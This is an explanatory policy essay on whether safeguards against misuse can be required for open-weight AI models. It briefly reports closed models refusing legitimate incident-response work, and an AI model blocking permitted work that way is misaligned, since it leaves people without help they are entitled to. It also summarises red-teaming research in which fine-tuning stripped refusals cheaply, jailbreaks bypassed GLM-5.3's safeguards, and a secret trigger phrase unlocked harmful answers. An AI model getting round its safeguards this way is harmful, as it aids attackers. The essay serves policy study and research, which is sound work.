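# Requiring safeguards against misuse in AI models, and the objection that open-weight release makes such rules unworkable

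## What a developer can control before and after releasing a model's weights

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone may download, run and change. Since 2023, such models have become more capable and more common, and governments have tried to make AI developers secure their models against misuse. Misuse here means deliberate use to cause serious harm, such as getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Accidents, and misbehaviour that arises in the model itself, are separate problems. Some advocates of open release object that such a duty is unworkable for open-weight models, because the developer loses control at release and anyone with a copy can remove the protections. This objection is a claim about what people are able to do, so it can be checked against cases. Checking it requires knowing what a developer hands over when it publishes a model, and which protections are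 included.

### Weights, and how open "open" is

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights, using an enormous quantity of text, until the outputs are good. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey guided in part by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough hardware to run them can use the model without anything further from the company that trained it.

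The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and people use the model through a chatbot or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). The weights of an open-weight model are public. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to the unrestricted release of weights, training data and code. Four of the seven count as closed, including one where customers can fine-tune the model through an API, as some companies allow. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. These customers can use the fine-tuned model but never receive its weights.

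People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates how much the developer has shared. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. Most "open" AI releases leave out the training data and training code, so a downloader can run and modify the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. Some also carry restrictive licences, as Meta's Llama models do. These differences matter little for misuse, though. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that access to the weights is what allows someone to repurpose a model. A rule about misuse therefore has to deal with the weights whether or not the rest is public.

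Anyone can also copy or modify a released model and publish the result, which is called a derivative model. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, including originals and derivatives, according to Özcan and colleagues.

### Which safeguards leave with the weights

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. Some safeguards are part of the model's weights, so every download includes them. Others, called service safeguards, are measures the developer applies while running the model for its customers. These stay on the developer's servers when someone downloads the weights.

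The earliest safeguard is data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material, such as text on making pathogens more transmissible, before training so that the model never learns it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences available, because a downloader cannot reactivate a capability the model never had. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. However, a user can still paste the missing information into a request or connect the model to a search tool, and a determined user can train the model on it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that used less than 1% of the computation of the training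 run it served, but removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. In some fields, such as hacking, it may not be possible to separate dangerous material from useful material, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

In refusal training, which follows the main training, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests by itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and leaves the capabilities underneath intact. The effects of refusal training remain in the released weights, but anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model too, and experiments since 2023 have removed refusals this way at little cost. Tamper resistance is the degree to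 which a safeguard survives such attempts by someone who has the weights.

Input and output filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check each request before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the user. Users of a hosted service cannot switch them off. Some developers publish their filters with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says published filters still have some value because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated abusers and give companies that build products on the model a starting point.

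Monitoring and account bans depend on requests passing through the developer's servers. A provider that sees the traffic can look for patterns of abuse, limit how much any one customer generates, check who customers are and cut off their access. When people run a model on their own machines, the developer can't see their requests and may not even know who they are. Developers can try to mark the weights so that investigators can later trace a derivative to its source, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that such marks can be defeated with some effort. The marks also help only after harm has occurred.

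A developer that hosts its model can repair it while it is in use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version without needing users' agreement. The problem was a fault in the model rather than misuse, but a developer can respond to misuse in the same way. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version and recommend it, but nobody has to install it, and an abuser who prefers the flawed version will keep it.

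Withdrawing a model is the bluntest of these measures. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It did so three days after launch, as Stan reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025 that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. It could slow the spread by no longer offering the download, but it could not disable the copies already made.

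| Safeguard | Where it sits | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | In the weights, as knowledge the model lacks | Survives, though users can supply the missing information or train it back in |
| Refusal training | In the weights, as learned behaviour | Travels with every copy, but anyone with the weights can try to train it away |
| Input and output filters | In separate programs around the model | Survive only where the person running the model keeps them on |
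| Monitoring | In the developer's service | Lost for every copy that others run |
| Account bans | In the developer's service | Lost for every copy that others run |
| Updates | In the developer's service | Become optional for users |
| Withdrawal | In the developer's service | Lost for existing copies; new downloads can still be stopped at the source |

Closed models can still be misused. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its refusal training, and Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance to them is not currently possible. Fine-tuning through an API can also weaken refusals. But when a safeguard on a closed model fails, the developer can notice, fix the safeguard and ban the account. The developer of an open-weight model has to get as much right as it can before release.

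### Two duties called "security"

Discussions of AI rules use the word "security" for two largely unrelated duties. One is weight security, which means protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering by hackers, spies or disloyal employees. The defences are access controls, guarded buildings, vetted staff and trustworthy hardware. The other is preventing users from misusing the model. Someone misusing it may be a paying customer who wants its help with something harmful and has no need to steal the weights.

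Weight security matters a great deal for closed models, because a thief would get the most capable systems without the safeguards built into the developer's service. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They also report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and they expect some remedies, such as securing hardware supply chains, to take years.

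A developer's duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends when it publishes them, because anyone can then download them. Until then, the duty applies in full to an open-weight developer. Between the end of training and the release, the company may still decide to hold the model back because of test results, and a theft would take that decision out of its hands. After release, the developer has the smaller job of making sure that people download the model it published and not an altered copy. This protects the people who download the model, but it doesn't stop them from misusing it against others.

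The duty to prevent misuse becomes more pressing when a developer publishes a model's weights, because strangers can then use the model unsupervised for the first time. Publication also leaves the developer with fewer ways to prevent misuse. The common label "unsecured" blurs the difference between protecting weights from theft and protecting the public from misuse. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, applies it to open-weight models, meaning both that the developer chose not to guard the weights and that the models threaten public safety. A company can secure its weights perfectly until release and still publish a model that is easy to misuse.

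### Where a rule can bite

A developer loses control of a model when it releases the weights, but there are other points between the first training run and an attack, and other people who could act. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, bases a theory of regulation on this in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). Buytaert compares it to the regulation of drink-driving. Governments set safety standards for carmakers, license drivers, limit drivers' blood alcohol and can take away a bar's licence, and each rule applies to whoever controls that decision.

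Only the developer can act during training, and a rule could require it to filter data, keep records or guard the weights. Lawmakers who want to spare small projects often apply such rules only above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Harris suggested 10^26 operations as one possible sign of a higher-risk model, along with others such as having more than 10 billion weights.

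Evaluators also test models before release, but they have to test open-weight models differently. They can examine a closed model as customers will use it, with its filters and monitoring in place. Testing a model with those safeguards does not show what someone who downloads the weights could do. The UK AI Security Institute therefore calls for audits with full access to the weights, in which evaluators fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and measure the result. In this worst-case test, they examine the most dangerous form that a capable attacker could give the model. Evaluators may also assess marginal risk, which is how much danger the release would add to what people can already do with existing models and other tools.

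The decision to release the weights is the last point at which the developer controls every copy of the model. In many cases nobody outside the company has a say in it, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers rely solely on their own judgment, with no shared standard. A rule could require release in stages instead of simply permitting or forbidding it. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, the company took a staged approach when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only once its safety evaluations were complete. In a staged release like this, the developer can still monitor use and withdraw the model until the weights are published.

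Companies that host models can also limit misuse. Most people get models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope, which can refuse or remove modified versions built for harm. Hugging Face took down GPT-4chan, a model trained to write hate speech in the style of the internet forum 4chan, but only after more than 1,500 downloads. Harris found it still freely available elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal is a significant barrier to casual abusers but a weak one to motivated actors. Companies that run open-weight models on their own servers for paying customers have more control, because they see the traffic and could monitor it and ban accounts much as the developer of a closed model does.

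Finally, some controls apply when a model is used. Someone who builds a product on a model decides which data and tools it can access and which of its actions need a person's approval. A user who sets out to do harm is liable under ordinary criminal law. Rules can also apply to suppliers of other things an attacker needs, for instance by requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. Developers try to restrict use through licence terms, but these are hard to enforce. As evidence, Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's licence, which forbade military use of its Llama models but allegedly did not stop Chinese military researchers from using them.

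### Five claims inside one objection

The unworkability objection combines several claims, and one can accept some of them while rejecting others. Two of the clearest statements of these claims are Buytaert's essay and Microsoft's open letter of July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), both from the summer of 2026. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 companies that had signed the letter by early August, including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI. The essay and the letter each make some of the claims the objection relies on, but neither rejects all regulation. The letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions", and Buytaert wants duties on developers, hosts, product builders and users alike.

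1. The developer has no control after release. Microsoft's letter grants that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The point has a longer history: *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Kapoor and colleagues that lists the inability to rescind access and the inability to monitor use among five distinctive properties of open-weight models. If that is so, the objection runs, a duty to monitor users or recall a model asks for something no open-weight developer can do.

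2. Safeguards can be removed. Buytaert accepts that a developer cannot ensure that its safeguards stay in place once the weights are public. The same fact supports opposite conclusions. Buytaert treats it as part of the strongest case for restricting a release, and Harris draws from it a demand for stricter rules. In the unworkability objection it is a reason not to require safeguards in the first place, since anyone who means harm will take them out.

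3. Nobody can foresee every derivative model. The nearest statement of this comes from Tse and colleagues, who write that a developer has to reason about a whole range of possible variants where a closed developer has a single system to assess. Downstream users can fine-tune a model, merge it with others, compress it or use it for distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. The framework's answer is worst-case testing, so for Tse and colleagues this is a difficulty to manage. Opponents of a rule can turn it into an objection: no company can vouch for models that other people have yet to build.

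4. Foreign developers and copies are out of reach. A national law binds companies within its jurisdiction, while several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and a downloaded file crosses borders easily. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if doing so meaningfully reduced the danger, and not if it "merely shift[ed] access to another country or distribution channel." Microsoft's letter adds that premature restrictions on open models could drive innovation overseas.

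5. Compliance costs favour large closed companies. Buytaert warns that rules which only the largest laboratories can satisfy could shield them from competition without necessarily making anyone safer, and could leave other organisations dependent on a handful of providers whose systems they cannot inspect. This claim does not need compliance to be impossible. It would hold even if every requirement could be met, so long as meeting it cost a university or a start-up proportionately far more than it cost a company with its own safety and legal departments.

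## Experiments that removed safeguards by fine-tuning

Researchers have tested the second claim in the unworkability objection, that safeguards can be removed, more thoroughly than the others. Since 2023 they have stripped the refusal training from a series of models and published what it cost and how the models behaved afterwards. The results mostly support the claim. Whether governments should therefore stop requiring safeguards is a separate question, which depends on who wants to misuse a model and how much effort they will make.

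### What refusal training changes

Refusal training is tiny compared with the main training run, where a model learns subjects such as chemistry and programming. A model can be trained to decline certain requests without losing any of its knowledge.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, calculates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying how accurately it answers questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge by how often it complies with harmful requests. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 60% of the questions right and complies with 2% of the requests scores 0.6 × 0.02, or about 0.01. If someone removes the refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the score becomes 0.57, although the model has learned no biology. The difference between the two scores is the "safety gap", and a test of the model as released would miss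 it.

Experiments suggest that safeguards leave a model's harmful capabilities in place, mainly because so little fine-tuning is needed to bring them out. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes models that were fine-tuned on ten harmful examples and then complied with many kinds of harmful request, including some for malware, that they had never been trained on. Ten examples can't teach a model to program, so the fine-tuning must have uncovered an ability the model already had.

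### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on as few as ten examples. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API, and the other was the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received the worst grade. After fine-tuning on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, 88.8% did. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples, and to about 80% with 50 or 100.

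Users could also weaken safeguards by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a popular dataset of harmless instructions, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

Two other studies tested how cheaply someone could completely undo a large company's safety work. Meta had hired more than 350 people for one stage of Llama 2's safety training. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid that training in the 13-billion-weight version for less than $200. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did the same to the largest version, also for less than $200, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. Neither team published its modified model or its training data.

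| Model | Experiment | Reported cost | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | Qi and colleagues | Under $0.20 | Harmful answers | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Qi and colleagues | Not stated | Harmful answers | 0.3% | 50% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | Gade and colleagues | Under $200 | Refusals | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | Lermen and colleagues | Under $200 | Refusals | 95% | 0.6% |

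The modified models were about as capable as before. The 13-billion-weight model did slightly worse on most general tests, and the 70-billion-weight model did very slightly better on the two that Lermen and colleagues used. The price had fallen further by June 2024, when Volkov (2024) reported in *BadLlama 3* that the safety training could be removed from a small Llama 3 model in 30 minutes at essentially no cost.

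These numbers measure how easily fine-tuning removes refusals, not how much harm the resulting models could do. A model that agrees to help may still give useless answers. To check for this, Gade and colleagues had a person rate the answers, which averaged between "moderately" and "very" helpful. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their grading doesn't account for how serious each harm would be. Lermen and colleagues thought models of that time posed limited misuse risks and were more worried about later ones.

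### Current open-weight models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, *TamperBench*, which applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including five variants trained to resist the removal of safeguards. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the tampered model complied with harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. For every model, at least one such attack scored above 0.74.

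The limit matters because heavy-handed tampering can damage a model. Without it, Hossain and colleagues got some models that appeared more harmful but may have lost the ability to give practical help. A copy stripped of its safeguards may therefore be less dangerous than the original's capabilities suggest, although a careful attacker can usually avoid the damage.

The word "leading" in the University of Waterloo's announcement of the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, is a slight overstatement, because the best open-weight models are much bigger than any the study tested. None of the 21 models has more than 8 billion weights, and the additional tests of larger ones stop at 70 billion.

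Evidence on larger or more recent models is less complete but supports the same conclusion. Curry (2026) reported in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* that in May 2026 researchers used a purpose-built tool to remove the protections from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 within minutes. The models then responded to prompts about creating a biological weapon. Google didn't dispute the result. According to Digital Today, it called the problem an "already known technical challenge" for open models and said it evaluates its own strictly before release.

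Removing safeguards is more dangerous in a more capable model such as GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in stages in August 2026. Anthropic's researchers tested whether it could build a complete exploit, or working code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for known bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. The blog post *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports these figures and puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. That would be more than the 2023 experiments cost, but a small criminal group could still afford it.

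An attacker may not even need to fine-tune a model to get past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, so independent replication would be useful. If the result holds, GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak before anyone tampered with them, and Z.AI could have strengthened them before release.

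None of this shows how much damage has followed. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that by October 6, 2026, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because a month is a short time and attackers rarely disclose which model they used.

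### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

The most lopsided result in the 2023 experiments came from a closed model, which gives advocates of open release a good reply. Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that the weakness affects any model whose provider offers fine-tuning, so restricting open weights doesn't address the underlying problem. Henderson and colleagues (2024) went nearly as far, judging that open and closed models were on a "relatively even playing field" once customers could fine-tune them, and urging policymakers not to build rules around the distinction.

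In 2023, OpenAI screened customers' fine-tuning data, but its system flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. Better screening was possible, since GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst grade when asked to judge them. But GPT-4 did not flag another set of ten examples with nothing overtly harmful in them, and fine-tuning on that set still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3%. Testing a model after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues trained one version that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the request included a secret phrase.

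A closed provider, however, can add its own safety examples to whatever the customer uploads. When Qi and colleagues tried this on the 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23%, which is still far too high. More importantly, the provider still runs the fine-tuned model, so it can filter the answers and delete the modified version. Anthropic, for example, automatically screens requests to its closed models and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Hossain and colleagues note that defences that work during fine-tuning, or that repair a model afterwards, depend on someone controlling the fine-tuning. With a downloaded model, only the person doing the fine-tuning has that control.

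Fine-tuning can remove safeguards from both open and closed models, but only the developer of a closed model can contain the consequences. The provider can withdraw a customer's altered version of a closed model once it notices the change, whereas someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model has a file they can keep and share. It is less clear how well providers use this control. The fine-tuning results above are for a 2023 model, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about them before publication so that it could improve its defences.

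### Does "removable" mean "pointless to require"?

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, considers the objection that reviewers might approve a model that is reasonably safe with its guardrails on, while bad actors use a different model with the guardrails removed. He replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, and nobody concludes that closed models should go without them.

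Opponents are therefore inconsistent if they object only to rules for open models. But they could resolve this by rejecting rules for closed models too. To show that a removable safeguard is worth having, one has to look at how it affects different people.

The experiments show that refusal training barely slows a determined misuser, who will spend some money and a few evenings removing it or find someone who can. They provide little evidence about casual misusers, who try the model as it comes, perhaps with a trick copied from a forum, and give up if it keeps refusing. Removable safeguards are pointless only if nearly everyone who would do harm is determined, or if the determined few do nearly all the harm. The second assumption is plausible for biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic, but much less plausible for harassment or routine fraud, where the number of people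 involved matters a great deal.

The harder problem for defenders of safeguards is that once one determined person has stripped a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, a casual misuser only has to find it. Gade and colleagues had already found "uncensored" versions of several models on Hugging Face in 2023. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 stripped models there in July 2026. People also run these models. In *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, Vicens reported for Reuters in January 2026 that researchers had found hundreds of open models running on internet servers with their guardrails removed.

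Some companies now sell models with safeguards removed. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and on August 31 a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration launched a version without many of the usual safeguards. The company advertises AI that "doesn't say no" (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*).

Sharing modified copies therefore removes much, but not all, of a safeguard's value against casual misusers. Most people use open-weight models through an app or service built by someone else, and if the builder used the official version, its refusals are still in place. The copies in circulation may also follow fewer harmful instructions than a version an expert could make. In 2023 the leading public "uncensored" version of Llama 2's 13-billion-weight model followed 60–80% of harmful instructions, depending on the category, while the unpublished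 BadLlama followed about 99.5% in most categories. That gap may well have narrowed since.

Shared copies also have to be hosted somewhere. MacCarthy argues that people get and run large models mainly through hosting sites and cloud companies, which US law can reach, just as it can reach a start-up in Palo Alto. So far the hosts have removed few models. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up.

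Safeguards mostly delay a determined misuser, and for GLM-5.3 the delay was less than a month. Even that could be useful if defenders use the time to find and patch flaws, but a government would be unwise to rely on refusal training to keep a really dangerous capability from people who would misuse it. A rule that only required developers to train their models to refuse would be easy to comply with and would do little to prevent the worst misuse.

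Gade and colleagues and Lermen and colleagues, who ran the 2023 experiments, both wanted developers to assess what fine-tuning could do to a model before deciding whether to release its weights. A developer can do that for any model it trains. Neither group concluded that developers should be excused from trying to prevent misuse.

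## The 2024 US inquiry into open weights and the test of marginal risk

A model without its safeguards may still add little danger if people can already get the same help from a search engine or an older model. In 2024 the US government centered an official inquiry into open-weight models on this added danger, known as marginal risk.

The inquiry began with an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. Section 4.6 required the commerce secretary to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to recommend a policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its conclusions that July.

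The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

### What the main camps submitted

Most organisations that commented favoured open models. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises comments from about 30 organisations, including the Wikimedia Foundation and the US Chamber of Commerce, and few of them wanted restrictions. The Open Source Initiative itself advocates openness, so its selection is not a fair sample.

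Meta (2024) argued that if the United States restricted open models, other countries would fill the gap. It compared such restrictions to old export controls on encryption in web browsers, which the government largely abandoned. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) drew the same lesson and predicted that restrictions would be "ultimately ineffective at addressing risk", which is close to the unworkability objection. Hugging Face (2024) observed that every recent prominent closed model had been followed by a comparable open one.

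Meta, one of the strongest advocates of open release, still wanted common tests and standard risk thresholds. It also disclosed that it had withheld the weights of its AudioBox model from the public and released the model only to a small group of researchers, because people could use it to impersonate voices.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI, took the most cautious position. MIRI (2024) thought that the models of the time probably couldn't cause a catastrophe, but it wanted to set a precedent for later models that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that this won't cause significant harm.

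OpenAI (2024) took a middle position. It proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more assess catastrophic risks before any release, open or closed, and that cheaper models be exempt. For open weights, it wanted the tests to cover malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI also pointed out that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, which would have been impossible with open weights. But OpenAI sold access to closed models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned NTIA to be wary of risk claims from companies that wanted protection from competitors.

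### The six steps

The most detailed method for measuring marginal risk came from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors included academics as well as staff of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, all of which publish or host open models. They adapted the way computer security specialists analyse threats, and asked for six things:

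1. Identify the threat. An analyst should name the misuse, explain how someone would carry it out, and say who that might be. A lone hacker and a government have different methods and resources.
2. Describe the existing risk. Phishing, for example, was common long before language models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Show what open models add. A filter that catches phishing emails may work equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, in which case the added risk is small.
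5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the new risk, including by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and judged six incomplete. Four, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, lacked any evidence for the fourth step. The biological weapons study had found that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but such information was also on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps do not mean the studies were wrong. The gaps also do not show that the risk is low.

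Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps themselves to two kinds of misuse. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had free tools for this, there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They rated the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people as considerable. Photoshop could already produce such images, but open models let people without any skill make them of a specific person on a laptop or phone, and victims had already come forward.

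The low rating for software flaws rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption was reasonable in early 2024, but it is much less safe now that GLM-5.3 can build working browser exploits. Anyone citing the 2024 rating today would need to redo the analysis.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a certain kind of attack has the following chance of happening in any given year. All the numbers are invented.

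| Situation | Chance of an attack per year |
|---|---|
| No AI models exist | 1.0% |
| Only today's models exist | 1.4% |
| A developer also offers a new model as a closed service | 1.5% |
| The developer publishes the new model's weights instead | 1.6% |

Publishing the weights raises the risk by 0.2 percentage points compared with today's models. Only half of that increase is due to openness, because a closed service would have added 0.1 points. Compared with a world without AI, the increase is 0.6 points. A rule prohibiting any release that raised the risk by at least 0.5 points would therefore allow this model if the baseline were today's models, but prohibit it if the baseline were a world without AI.

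How much 0.2 points matters depends on the harm. It means one more attack every 500 years on average. That would hardly matter for a fraud with a few hundred victims, but if the attack would kill a million people, the release would cause an average of 2,000 deaths a year. Real assessments seldom produce numbers like these, and NTIA called quantifying marginal risk "extremely difficult".

### Why NTIA recommended monitoring

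NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed weights, from other technology such as search engines and smaller models, and from weights that are already public. The last comparison matters because a restriction works best on weights that are not yet public.

NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. It found that no model available at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and that the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear. Restrictions would have hampered the research needed to learn more, and they might have driven talent and investment abroad without stopping foreign releases. Promoting openness without monitoring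 would have left the government poorly prepared if the risks grew. NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out.

NTIA accepted that developers lose control of a model at release and that users can strip out its safeguards. It inferred that any restriction should come before release, and did not endorse the objection that such rules are unworkable. It kept several options open, including mandatory staged release, licensing, and requiring hosting sites to keep certain weights off their platforms.

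NTIA proposed that the government monitor for warning signs and act when they crossed a set threshold. It illustrated this with a grid for weapons, based on how much training a person would need to make one with a model's help and how easily they could get the materials. If someone with a relevant master's degree could make the weapon using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials. If it took a doctorate, NTIA suggested restricting only the materials. NTIA admitted that the government mostly lacked the expertise to run such a system.

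Models that make fake sexual images can have far fewer than 10 billion weights, so the order's definition largely excluded the misuse for which Kapoor and colleagues had the clearest evidence. NTIA discussed these images anyway and recommended looking at more than a model's size.

### Objections to the test

The baseline rises with every release. Suppose that in the invented example, four more developers each publish a model that adds another 0.2 points. Each model passes the 0.5-point test when compared with the models before it, yet the yearly chance of an attack reaches 2.4%, more than double what it was without AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this problem and found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that when competitors have relaxed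 their safeguards, a company may wrongly assume that it can do the same without increasing the total risk.

A fixed baseline solves this, but it counts the whole increase in risk against the latest model, which seems unfair if earlier models already give attackers nearly everything they need. Blocking the latest model would then protect hardly anyone. A regulator therefore needs to compare a new model with existing ones to learn what blocking it would achieve, and with a world without AI to learn whether the total risk has become unacceptable. If it has, stopping one release won't bring it down, so the remedy may be better defences or a rule for all developers.

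*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives, and argues that developers should instead coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks. This is a strong argument against letting companies choose their own baseline. It has less force against a government deciding on a single release, because the government has to consider what its decision would change. NTIA anticipated part of the objection, cautioning that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another one.

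Release is also permanent, but marginal risk can change after it is measured. MIRI pointed out that people keep finding new ways to prompt models, fine-tune them and equip them with tools, so a model that seems harmless at release may later become dangerous. Testing modified versions helps, but testers can only use the techniques they know about. To allow for this, Tse and colleagues treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

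Waiting also has drawbacks, which the six steps leave out. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its systems. Anthropic's closed models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out, so the investigators used an open-weight model. Still, a developer that waits can publish the weights later, and it can't recall them once they are published.

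Perhaps the most serious objection is that the evidence may arrive too late. NTIA itself warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions "might arise only after" the models had been released. It proposed testing leading closed models, because open ones tend to reach the same capabilities later, and called the interval the "policymaking runway". MIRI roughly estimated this interval at two years in March 2024, but by November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put it at less than a year. That is enough time to run tests, but probably not to pass a law in response to the results.

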